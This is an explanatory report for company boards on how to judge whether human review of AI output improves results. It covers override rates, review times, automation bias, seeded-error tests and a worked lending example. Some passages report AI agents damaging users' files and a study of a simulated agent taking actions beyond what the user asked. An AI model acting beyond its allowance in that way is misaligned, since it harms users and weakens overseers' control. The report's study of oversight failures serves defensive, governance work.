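# Reporting AI oversight performance to boards: where human reviewers add value and where AI does better alone

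## Boards, AI oversight systems and sign-off records

Many companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft decisions, write code or answer customers have a person check the output before it takes effect. For example, a bank employee approves a loan decision that a model drafted, and a radiologist signs a scan report that software prepared. Managers often cite these checks to assure the company's board of directors that the AI is under control, and they offer records of who approved what as proof. Directors need different evidence to judge whether the checks improve the results, and they have little direct contact with the work.

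### What a board does

*Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines for banks from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, defines the board as the body that supervises management. Senior management is the core group of executives who run the bank day to day and answer to the board. The board approves the strategy, usually picks the chief executive, and agrees with the executives on how much risk the bank is willing to take. The executives then lend money, hire staff, and buy or build AI.

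The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, last revised in 2023), which covers listed companies in any industry, divides the work in much the same way. Some countries have two boards, one of executives and one that only supervises, while others put executives and outsiders on a single board. Directors who hold no management job are called non-executive directors.

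Boards delegate some of their work to committees of their own members. The audit committee oversees financial reporting and the auditors. It also receives the main audit reports and makes sure that managers fix the control weaknesses the auditors find. This follow-up is the part of its job most relevant to AI. The risk committee advises the board on how much risk to accept, and the chief risk officer regularly reports to it on limits, breaches and plans to deal with them. The Basel Committee says every systemically important bank (one whose failure would endanger the wider financial system) should have both committees, and strongly recommends them at other banks. According to the OECD, some countries let either committee oversee risk at companies outside finance. The full board remains responsible for the work it delegates.

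AI spans these divisions. *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, assigns AI strategy to the full board, and AI risks and model governance to the audit committee. Only 17% of the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, have a technology committee. At most of these companies, then, the audit or risk committee will probably assess whether human review works, if anyone on the board does.

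### Why directors rely on summaries

Directors serve part-time and meet periodically. Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that they have historically depended on managers to define the information they receive as well as to carry out the strategy. The Basel Committee makes this an explicit duty of senior managers, who should give the board the information it needs to supervise them and judge their performance. The arrangement seems hard to avoid, since managers know the business best, but it means that a head of lending who introduced an AI tool and promised savings from it may also choose the figures directors use to judge whether it is safe.

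Corporate governance has some safeguards against this. The Basel Committee says directors should question and critically review what managers tell them. It also describes three "lines of defence": business units that take and manage risks, risk and compliance staff independent of those units, and internal auditors independent of both. The chief risk officer should be able to meet the board without executive directors present. The OECD also recommends that directors have access to outside advice at the company's expense and, where the company relies on complex risk models, that they be warned of the models' possible shortcomings.

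None of this helps if the company hasn't collected the relevant data. Jørgensen expects AI to narrow the gap, because directors can now run analyses that used to require a manager's staff. That is plausible for questions that can be answered from the company's records. But even with an excellent AI assistant, a director cannot work out how many wrong loan decisions reviewers let through if the bank never checked those decisions afterwards.

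Directors seem to be aware that they lack both AI skills and information. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needs stronger AI skills. When asked to choose up to three AI risks that concern them most, 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs and the weaker human judgement that results. PwC reports in its guide that only 18% of directors say the metrics they receive linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance are good or excellent. The guide's sample metrics for boards include the share of high-risk systems that pass validation and the number of serious incidents that staff escalate, but none of the sample metrics shows whether human review has improved any results.

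### An oversight system at work

An oversight system is the people, tools and rules an organisation uses to check AI output and, if necessary, change or stop it. A hypothetical but fairly ordinary case shows the parts.

A bank receives 12,000 applications for personal loans in a quarter. An AI model processes each applicant's income, debts and repayment history and drafts a decision to approve or decline, with an amount, an interest rate and a short list of reasons. The draft goes to a loan officer, who can open the documents behind it. The officer either approves the draft or overrides it by changing or rejecting it, and the software logs the officer's name, the time and the final decision. Each month a lending manager pulls a few dozen files and checks that the officers followed the procedure, for instance that they gave a reason for each override. At the end of the quarter, the manager's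 department summarizes this on one page for the risk committee, which passes it on to the board. The directors learn that the model drafted 12,000 decisions, that officers reviewed 100% of them and changed 4%, and that the manager found no serious breach of procedure in the sampled files.

Information is lost at every step. The officers know which files were hard, but the log records little more than the outcome. The manager learns whether officers followed the procedure but much less about whether they decided correctly, because someone would have to judge each case again or wait a year or two to see who repays. The board sees the 480 changed decisions only as a percentage, and the directors cannot tell the good changes from the bad ones.

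*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a comparable case in hiring, where an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio produces poor transcripts, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower the scores of suitable people. A tool warns the hiring manager of bad audio and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. But with many applicants and little time for each, the manager may not notice that a score is unsound. When the researchers wrote down everyone's role, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

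### Reviewing outputs, monitoring the system, checking compliance

The loan officer, the lending manager and the bank's compliance staff could all claim to oversee the AI, but they look at different things. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which apply to the loan case as follows.

| Layer | What people watch | Who does it at the bank | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they do harm | A loan officer with a draft decision | Change or reject the draft |
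| Systemic | Patterns across many outputs | An analyst who tracks approvals and defaults month by month | Retrain or restrict the model, or change how officers work |
| Compliance | Whether the use of AI meets laws and contracts | A compliance officer who tests refusals against lending law | Demand changes or stop the use of the model |

Some faults are visible from only one of these positions. An officer who handles forty files a day cannot see that the model declines applicants from one district slightly too often, because each refusal looks reasonable on its own. An analyst with three months of data can see that pattern, but doesn't know about the payslip the model misread this morning. So people in one layer need a way to alert people in another. In a radiology example from the same framework, a radiologist corrects individual reports and a clinical safety officer reviews the patterns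 that emerge. The clinical lead can then suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

The lending manager's monthly sample is harder to classify. It is a compliance check if the manager checks that officers followed the procedure, and systemic monitoring if the manager decides each sampled case afresh and counts the errors. A board paper could call either one "quality assurance", but only the fresh decisions give information about whether the officers were right.

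Gaube and colleagues think that real-time review may be infeasible when many AI agents act on one another's output, and that companies may need to contain such systems with guardrails set before deployment.

### When oversight counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework after a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. The most important part of the definition for a board is the last, which measures the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system.

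By that test, a complete set of approvals does not by itself show that oversight worked. The definition gives no baseline for "reduced", but the natural one is the same AI system running without the oversight. The severity of mistakes matters as well as their number. An officer who stops one ruinous loan may do more good than a colleague who corrects twenty small interest-rate mistakes.

The framework also sets out what reviewers need to have any such effect. They must receive the right information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. They then need the authority, skill and time to act. A loan officer who sees only the model's summary of a payslip lacks the right information. One who has the payslip but also a target of one file every three minutes may never read it.

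Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, according to Gaube and colleagues, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The model cannot assess a self-employed applicant with income from abroad, say, and the file goes to an officer.
- **Error detection.** The AI produces an answer and the person has to notice that it is wrong. The officer spots that the model counted a one-off bonus as regular salary, and overrides the draft.
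- **Synergy.** The person steps in on wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together perform better than either would alone.

A board would need different evidence for handovers, error detection and synergy. For handovers, the directors would want to know whether the right files reached the officers and whether the officers dealt with them well. For error detection, they would need the share of wrong drafts that officers caught. Synergy requires the most evidence, because the board must also consider the harm reviewers do when they replace a right answer with a wrong one, and compare the combined results with those of the officers alone and the AI alone. A board that is still deciding whether to use the AI needs both comparisons. If the board has already decided to keep the AI and is considering whether to keep paying for review, the comparison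 with the AI alone is the relevant one.

### What a sign-off record contains

A sign-off record documents a named person's approval of an AI output or an AI system. For a single loan, it might include the application number, the model version, the draft, the officer's name, the time and the final decision. For a whole system, it might be a form on which the head of lending and the chief risk officer approve the model for use, with a date and any conditions. Fuller records also include reasons. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight that has space for the rationale behind decisions, to support accountability and audit.

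If an applicant complains, such records help the bank find out who made the decision and perhaps on what grounds. They also let an internal auditor pick out files that nobody reviewed. But a sign-off record doesn't show whether the approval was right. An officer who studied a file closely and one who clicked "approve" without opening it can leave the same entry. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control, and that when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of the people who designed the system. Their template has a separate place for the outcomes of oversight, such as reduced error rates. Data on whether review changed outcomes for better or worse belongs there.

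The officers' changes to the 480 loan decisions could have improved the bank's results or made them worse. If the officers corrected a wrong draft in 400 cases and spoiled a right one in the other 80, review left the bank with 320 fewer wrong decisions than the model would have made alone. If those figures were reversed, review added 320 wrong decisions. The board's quarterly page and the 100% sign-off rate would be the same in both cases, so a director has to ask whether review produced better results than the AI would have produced alone.

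## What sign-off records, override rates and review times can show

A manager can use the bank's approval log to work out how often officers override the model, how long they keep a file open and how many files they pass to a senior colleague. Many companies could produce similar figures within a day. But the log doesn't contain the right answer to any case.

### The argument against relying on sign-offs

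A complete set of sign-off records can't show on its own that review works, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave the same record. The records would look the same whether reviewers were catching most of the AI's errors or almost none.

A person can sign off a decision without giving it much thought. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager weighs up the score, profile and answers of the candidate who gets the job, but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave them a low score. The consulting firm BCG cites a 2023 case about credit applications at the EU's Court of Justice. By BCG's account, people ostensibly made the decisions but routinely relied on an algorithm's score alone, and the court found that the decisions were in effect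 automated.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier research. The person needs authority, knowledge, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues also require the first two. A signature is evidence of authority but provides very little evidence of the other three conditions.

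Some logs provide more information than a signature. If the software records which documents an officer opened, the bank can identify approvals where nobody opened the payslip, but not those where the officer opened it and misread it.

### What sign-offs are good for

Defenders of sign-offs could reply that these records still assign responsibility, make people more careful, and let someone audit the decisions later.

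Sign-offs assign responsibility, though not always to someone who can exercise it. They do little to prevent a failure if the person signing doesn't know enough to notice the error. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) reports that 92% of the IT leaders surveyed were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood the AI's limitations. In 63% of the organisations, the technology function was accountable for AI-supported decisions whose consequences often fell on other departments.

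There is little evidence on whether having to sign makes reviewers more careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's tendency to over-rely on automated output appears to vary with how accountable they are, so signing may have some effect. Experiments with other incentives have had mixed results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect from offering some participants a bonus for accurate checking. In an experiment with 450 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half the participants received a 20-cent bonus and an instant message telling them whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty AI advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who received neither. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback,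 but a loan officer who signs a file gets neither, and may learn a year later that the customer defaulted or may never find out.

The audit reply is the most persuasive. With sign-off records, an auditor can pull every file that a particular officer approved, or every file that a faulty version of the model drafted, and have someone decide those cases again. The new decisions are evidence of performance, and the sign-offs make it possible to collect them. Keeping records is easier than sampling and re-deciding cases, and a company that only keeps records has not collected this evidence. A board should therefore insist on sign-off records and also ask what anyone has learned from them.

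Erpenbach (2026) points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a whole system can also keep its approval, documentation and place on the risk register while its practical role changes. A provider may update the model. Staff may start to rank documents with a tool that the company approved for summarizing them, or defer so consistently to a decision aid that it makes the decisions. At the bank, branch staff might begin to use the loan model's output to choose which customers to invite to apply. Nobody would have assessed that use, even though it didn't break the approval procedure.

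Erpenbach proposes a functional continuity review, a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the company signed it off. Boards would treat major model updates, changes of provider and new links to other software as events that may reopen an approval. She would keep process controls, which she regards as the backbone of responsible AI use. She supports her case with reasoning and examples, not data on how often roles drift. However, PwC found that many organisations review their human oversight controls quarterly or less often, which suggests that drift could go unnoticed for months. The bank's board could use a functional continuity review to check that the approval still covers the model in use, but it would need other evidence to know whether loan officers catch the model's errors.

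### How often people accept wrong answers

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gives reason to think careless approval is fairly common. The weakness of sign-off records is therefore likely to matter in practice.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that predates the current generation of chatbots. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

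Studies with language models have had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI and its faults had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the errors probably reduced accuracy on the three flawed cases by more than this gap.

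The bonus experiment is part of a larger project that Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". Their participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), a set of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

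Beck and colleagues ran an experiment closer to office work, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure when they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, and this attitude predicted performance better than any demographic trait. The bank's procedure has the same flaw of making corrections more work than approvals, since officers must write a reason only when they override the model. The bank could even out the effort by also asking for a short reason on a random share of approvals.

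*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, but also four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent when domain experts did something close to their real job. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This counts against the idea that doctors simply copy the AI's output, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

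A loan officer is more like those specialists than like a crowd worker, which is a reason for some optimism. But an officer reviews forty files a day for years, while the experiments last about an hour. The experimenters also made errors common. In the Pakistani experiment, participants given flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases. A good model's errors are rare, and people are worse at spotting rare things. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so a bank has to measure its own reviewers' performance rather than rely on figures from the experiments.

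### Override rates

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is the easiest figure to compute from a log and probably the most tempting to put in a board paper. Suppose three banks each review 10,000 drafts and report an override rate of 1%.

| | Wrong drafts from the AI | Corrected errors | Missed errors | Introduced errors | Wrong decisions after review |
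|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank B | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Bank C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Bank A's reviewers are perfect, Bank B's let nine out of ten errors through, and Bank C would have done better without reviewers. The override rate doesn't show these differences because, leaving aside cases where a reviewer swaps one wrong answer for another, the number of overrides equals corrected errors plus introduced errors. That total excludes missed errors, which should worry a board most.

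Changes in the override rate over time are no easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% after a model update, the model may have improved or the officers may have started to trust it too much. If a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by changing drafts that were fine.

BCG proposes comparing the figure with the error rate found in tests before launch. If the tests suggest that a system errs 20% of the time and reviewers flag only 5% of its output, something is wrong. Even if every flag was justified, reviewers missed errors in at least 15% of all outputs, provided the system errs as often in use as it did in testing. BCG notes that a mismatch may reveal a problem with the system instead of the reviewers. Matching rates are weak reassurance. Bank C had 100 wrong drafts and 100 overrides, but reviewers overrode none of the wrong drafts.

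Anthropic, an AI company, has published override figures for Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but concedes that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The rates alone don't show whether this is because users pay more attention to a plan than to one of many commands, or because plans more often need changing.

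Sign-off records also leave out users who are no longer asked for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. A director who saw only the approval records would conclude that these users had stopped overseeing the agent, which may be wrong.

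Automatic approval does harm some users, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user had little basis for a decision.

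### Review time and escalation rate

Review time measures how long a file stays open or how long a reviewer takes to decide. It is useful mainly for showing that a full review did not happen. If the documents behind a loan take at least four minutes to read and an officer approved the file in 20 seconds, the officer did not read them in full. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, since the officer may have been doing something else while the file was open. Experienced reviewers may also be quick because they know where errors tend to occur. An average combines all these cases, so the share of approvals below some minimum plausible time is more informative.

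Even when reviewers spend time on the task, they may not achieve much. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating, though a log of their work would have shown complete coverage and steady effort.

The escalation rate is the share of cases passed to a person, or from one reviewer to someone more senior. Boards may read a high rate as caution. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical software guards for the same coding agent. One sends its human reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends five hundred. The second looks stricter, but each request uses up the reviewer's attention and pushes them towards approving everything. The paper models this fatigue and does not measure it in people.

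*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action, and about 15 points lower than with the AI reviewer. No real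 money or files were at risk, and some participants may not have minded the extra actions. Still, a system that escalates most doubtful cases to a person can provide weak protection.

A low escalation rate is also ambiguous. Officers may have met no hard cases, or they may avoid escalating because it takes too much paperwork. BCG describes organisations where reviewers must complete tedious steps to justify their belief that the AI is wrong, and others that have no escalation process.

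### Agreement between reviewers, and the AI's confidence

Companies sometimes have two people review the same cases and report how often they agree, which measures consistency. Two officers who approve everything agree perfectly, and high agreement is nearly automatic when overrides are rare. If two officers each override 4% of files at random, they will agree on about 92% of them (0.96² + 0.04²). The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two officers with that override rate who agree on 95% of files get a kappa of only about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

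Kappa doesn't solve the larger problem that both reviewers have seen the same AI output. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may then overstate quality, because the shared suggestion pulls everyone towards the same mistake. Low agreement can also understate quality. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* reached a kappa of 0.52, and the paper concludes that there is no single correct safety label for such actions. Low agreement at a bank may mean that its officers are poor, or that competent people differ on its loans. The bank would learn more if the second officer decided without seeing the model's draft.

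A more sophisticated check is whether overrides rise when the AI is less confident. Suppose the loan model marks 1,000 of its 10,000 drafts as uncertain, and officers override 8% of those and 0.2% of the rest. This is more encouraging than a flat rate because it suggests that officers focus on the drafts that most need review. But an officer could produce the same pattern by looking only at the uncertainty flag, in which case the human adds no information that the model lacked. The pattern also doesn't show how many of the model's confident errors officers catch. If 300 of the 9,000 confident drafts are wrong, the officers' 18 overrides in that group caught at most 18 of those errors.

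Confidence signals can still help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But a bank that installs such a light should expect overrides to follow it whether or not officers are thinking for themselves.

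### Seeded-error tests

None of these measures includes a known right answer to check reviewers' decisions against. A seeded-error test provides one, because someone places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch.

Airports have tested their security screeners this way for years. Screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, and real bombs almost never turn up, so an airport could employ a very poor screener for a decade without finding out. Software therefore inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1% to 4% of real bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a fake. If it was, they examine the bag again without it. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a screener detects.

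Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. To judge this they used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. By a standard formula, if a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching 0.9, the level ideally reached before a score affects someone's job, therefore takes almost four times as many fakes.

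The analysis also checked whether the scores predict performance outside the test, using 1,184 covert tests in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better on the real items. Their odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their hit rate on the fakes. So planted errors can be used to identify who is good at the job, at least in baggage screening.

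Anthropic ran what was in effect a seeded-error test of AI oversight. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence that fatigue matters. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The test environment was artificial, the testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so professionals guarding their own code may well catch more. But their rate would have to be several times higher to be reassuring. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe, but points out that the automated check still misses 11%.

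A bank that altered 1% of its 12,000 quarterly drafts would have 120 planted errors. If officers caught 96 of them, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about seven points. That is precise enough for a board, but not for judging individual officers. With five officers, each would see 24 planted errors a quarter and would need about a year to reach 100. The bank would also have to make sure that no altered draft reached a customer.

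UK guidance mentions such tests but does not require them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among the options to consider. The wording is loose, but the stated aim is to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO does expect organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, keep caseloads manageable, test samples of decisions, and report the test results to senior management. In March 2026 it began consulting on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The draft requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

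Planted errors also have weaknesses, most of which appear in the airport data. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic, and screeners sometimes recognize a fake because it looks artificial. Buser and colleagues found higher hit rates on the fakes than in the covert tests, and they caution that a screener who detects 90% of fakes should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. Scores also rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. As scores approached the maximum, the number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, to 189.

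A bank would have the same problem. Whoever plants the errors can only plant kinds they have thought of, and a misplaced decimal point in someone's income is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a complicated tax return. The catch rate is therefore better for comparing teams, or the same team over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through. Using new errors, ideally copied from the model's actual mistakes, would help. Frequent tests also change what they measure, because officers who expect planted errors look harder. BCG counts that as a benefit, but warns that too many tests use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

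The airport's system also recorded no usable data on false alarms. If a bank plants only wrong drafts, an officer who overrides every draft gets a perfect score, so the test has to include drafts the bank knows are right.

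## Human added value compared with the AI working alone

Human added value is the improvement in results that review brings over the AI-only baseline, meaning the results that would have followed had the AI's output taken effect without review. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

human added value = corrected errors − introduced errors

The formula leaves out AI errors that reviewers miss, since the AI alone would have made them too. These errors show how much room for improvement is left.

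Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same result for yes-or-no decisions. A final decision is right if the person accepted a right recommendation or overrode a wrong one. The AI alone is right whenever its recommendation is right, including when the person overrode it. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy cancels out the right recommendations that the person accepted and leaves correct overrides minus wrong ones.

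A loan draft also contains an amount and an interest rate, so an officer can replace one wrong answer with another. That override counts as zero because the decision was wrong both before and after it.

The formula also limits how much overriding can be useful. If an AI makes 400 errors, reviewers can correct at most 400, and every override beyond that must change a right answer. If reviewers override more than twice as many outputs as the AI gets wrong, the results must be worse than the AI's alone. This limit is 20% of outputs for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 2% for one that is right 99% of the time. A board can apply this test with only an override rate and a rough estimate of the AI's error rate, but a rate below the limit doesn't show whether the reviewers improved the results.

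### A worked example

Suppose the bank's model drafts 10,000 loan decisions and gets 400 of them wrong. Officers override 500 drafts. They correct an error in 240 cases, introduce an error in 180, and replace a wrong answer with a different wrong answer in 80. They also approve the other 80 wrong drafts, which are the missed errors.

After review, 340 decisions are wrong: 180 errors that officers introduced, 80 that they missed, and 80 wrong answers that they replaced with other wrong answers. Officers corrected 240 errors, so human added value is 240 − 180 = 60, and accuracy rises from 96% to 96.6%. A manager who counted every override of a wrong draft as a success would get 320 − 180 = 140, more than double the real gain.

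The officers probably helped a little, because their gain of 60, from 420 decisions that changed between right and wrong, has a margin of error of about 40 either way. Luck matters much more in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven of ten yes-or-no cases right and a person overrides three at random, the person will beat the AI about 18% of the time. Over many cases, overriding at random does harm. If 400 of 10,000 yes-or-no drafts were wrong, overriding 500 at random would correct about 20 errors and introduce about 480.

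The bank now divides its cases into routine applications and unusual ones, such as those from self-employed people with income from abroad.

| | All cases | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Corrected errors | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| Introduced errors | 180 | 150 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 340 | 250 | 90 |
| Human added value | +60 | −90 | +150 |
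| Hours of review, at three minutes a case | 500 | 400 | 100 |

Officers improved the unusual cases a great deal and made the routine ones worse. The overall gain of 60 hides both effects.

The officers were not especially careless with routine files. They spoiled 1.9% of the right drafts there, compared with 1.7% among the unusual cases. But the routine group contained 7,840 right drafts to spoil and only 160 wrong ones to fix. This is easier to see if the formula is written with rates:

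human added value = (share of wrong drafts corrected × number of wrong drafts) − (share of right drafts spoiled × number of right drafts)

Officers corrected 75% of the wrong drafts in unusual cases and 37.5% in routine ones. Had they also corrected 75% of the routine errors, they would have fixed 120 and introduced 150, so review would still have done net harm. When an AI is right 98% of the time, changing even a small share of its correct answers can add more errors than review removes.

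If the bank reviewed only the unusual cases, it would make 250 wrong decisions instead of 340 and save 400 hours. That assumes it can recognize an unusual case before anyone knows the right answer, and that officers who see only difficult files make the same decisions on them as before. The bank should also choose its groups in advance, because a manager who tries twenty ways of dividing the cases will probably find one in which the officers look good by luck.

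### Weighting errors by their cost

The simple count treats every error as equally bad. In lending, a loan the customer cannot repay may cost the bank $8,000, while refusing a good customer may cost it $1,000 in lost interest. A more general measure takes the cost of the AI's answer in each case, subtracts the cost of the final answer, and adds up the differences. An approved draft still contributes nothing, but an override that replaces one wrong answer with another can now count. If the model offers $30,000 to someone who can afford $10,000 and the officer cuts the offer to $12,000, the decision is still wrong but much less harmful.

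Weighting errors by their cost can turn a gain from human review into a loss. Suppose an introduced error costs twice as much as a corrected error saves, perhaps because officers mostly fix small mistakes in interest rates but sometimes refuse good customers. Human added value in the example is then 240 − (2 × 180) = −120, whereas the same decisions gave a gain of 60 before weighting. The unusual cases still show a gain of 120, but the routine cases show a loss of 240.

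Because people will disagree about how to weigh introduced errors against corrected ones, a bank can report the break-even ratio, which is the number of errors officers correct divided by the number they introduce. For all cases together it is 240 ÷ 180, or about 1.3, so the overall gain disappears if introduced errors are even moderately worse than corrected ones. For the unusual cases the ratio is 6, so review is worthwhile under almost any reasonable weighting. For the routine cases it is 0.4, so review helps only if an introduced error does less than 40% of the harm that correcting an error prevents.

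Someone also has to decide whose losses count. A wrongful refusal may harm the applicant far more than the bank. The same difficulty arises in criminal justice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail for some arrestees and not for others. The algorithm alone would have made more mistakes in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made with or without its advice. In particular, it tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble if released. A plain error rate gives an unnecessary bail order the same weight as the release of someone who then commits a violent crime. A person who thinks the violent crime is far worse could judge the algorithm less harshly. A board should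 therefore decide how much weight each kind of mistake gets before it sees the results, or managers may choose the weights that make their system look best.

### Subtracting the cost of review

At three minutes a case, the officers in the example spend 500 hours to avoid a net 60 errors, or about 8 hours and 20 minutes per error. If a wrong decision uses up less staff time than that to correct, including any lost money converted to hours, the bank would be better off without the review. Reviewing the unusual cases takes 40 minutes per error avoided, but reviewing the routine cases takes 400 hours and adds 90 errors.

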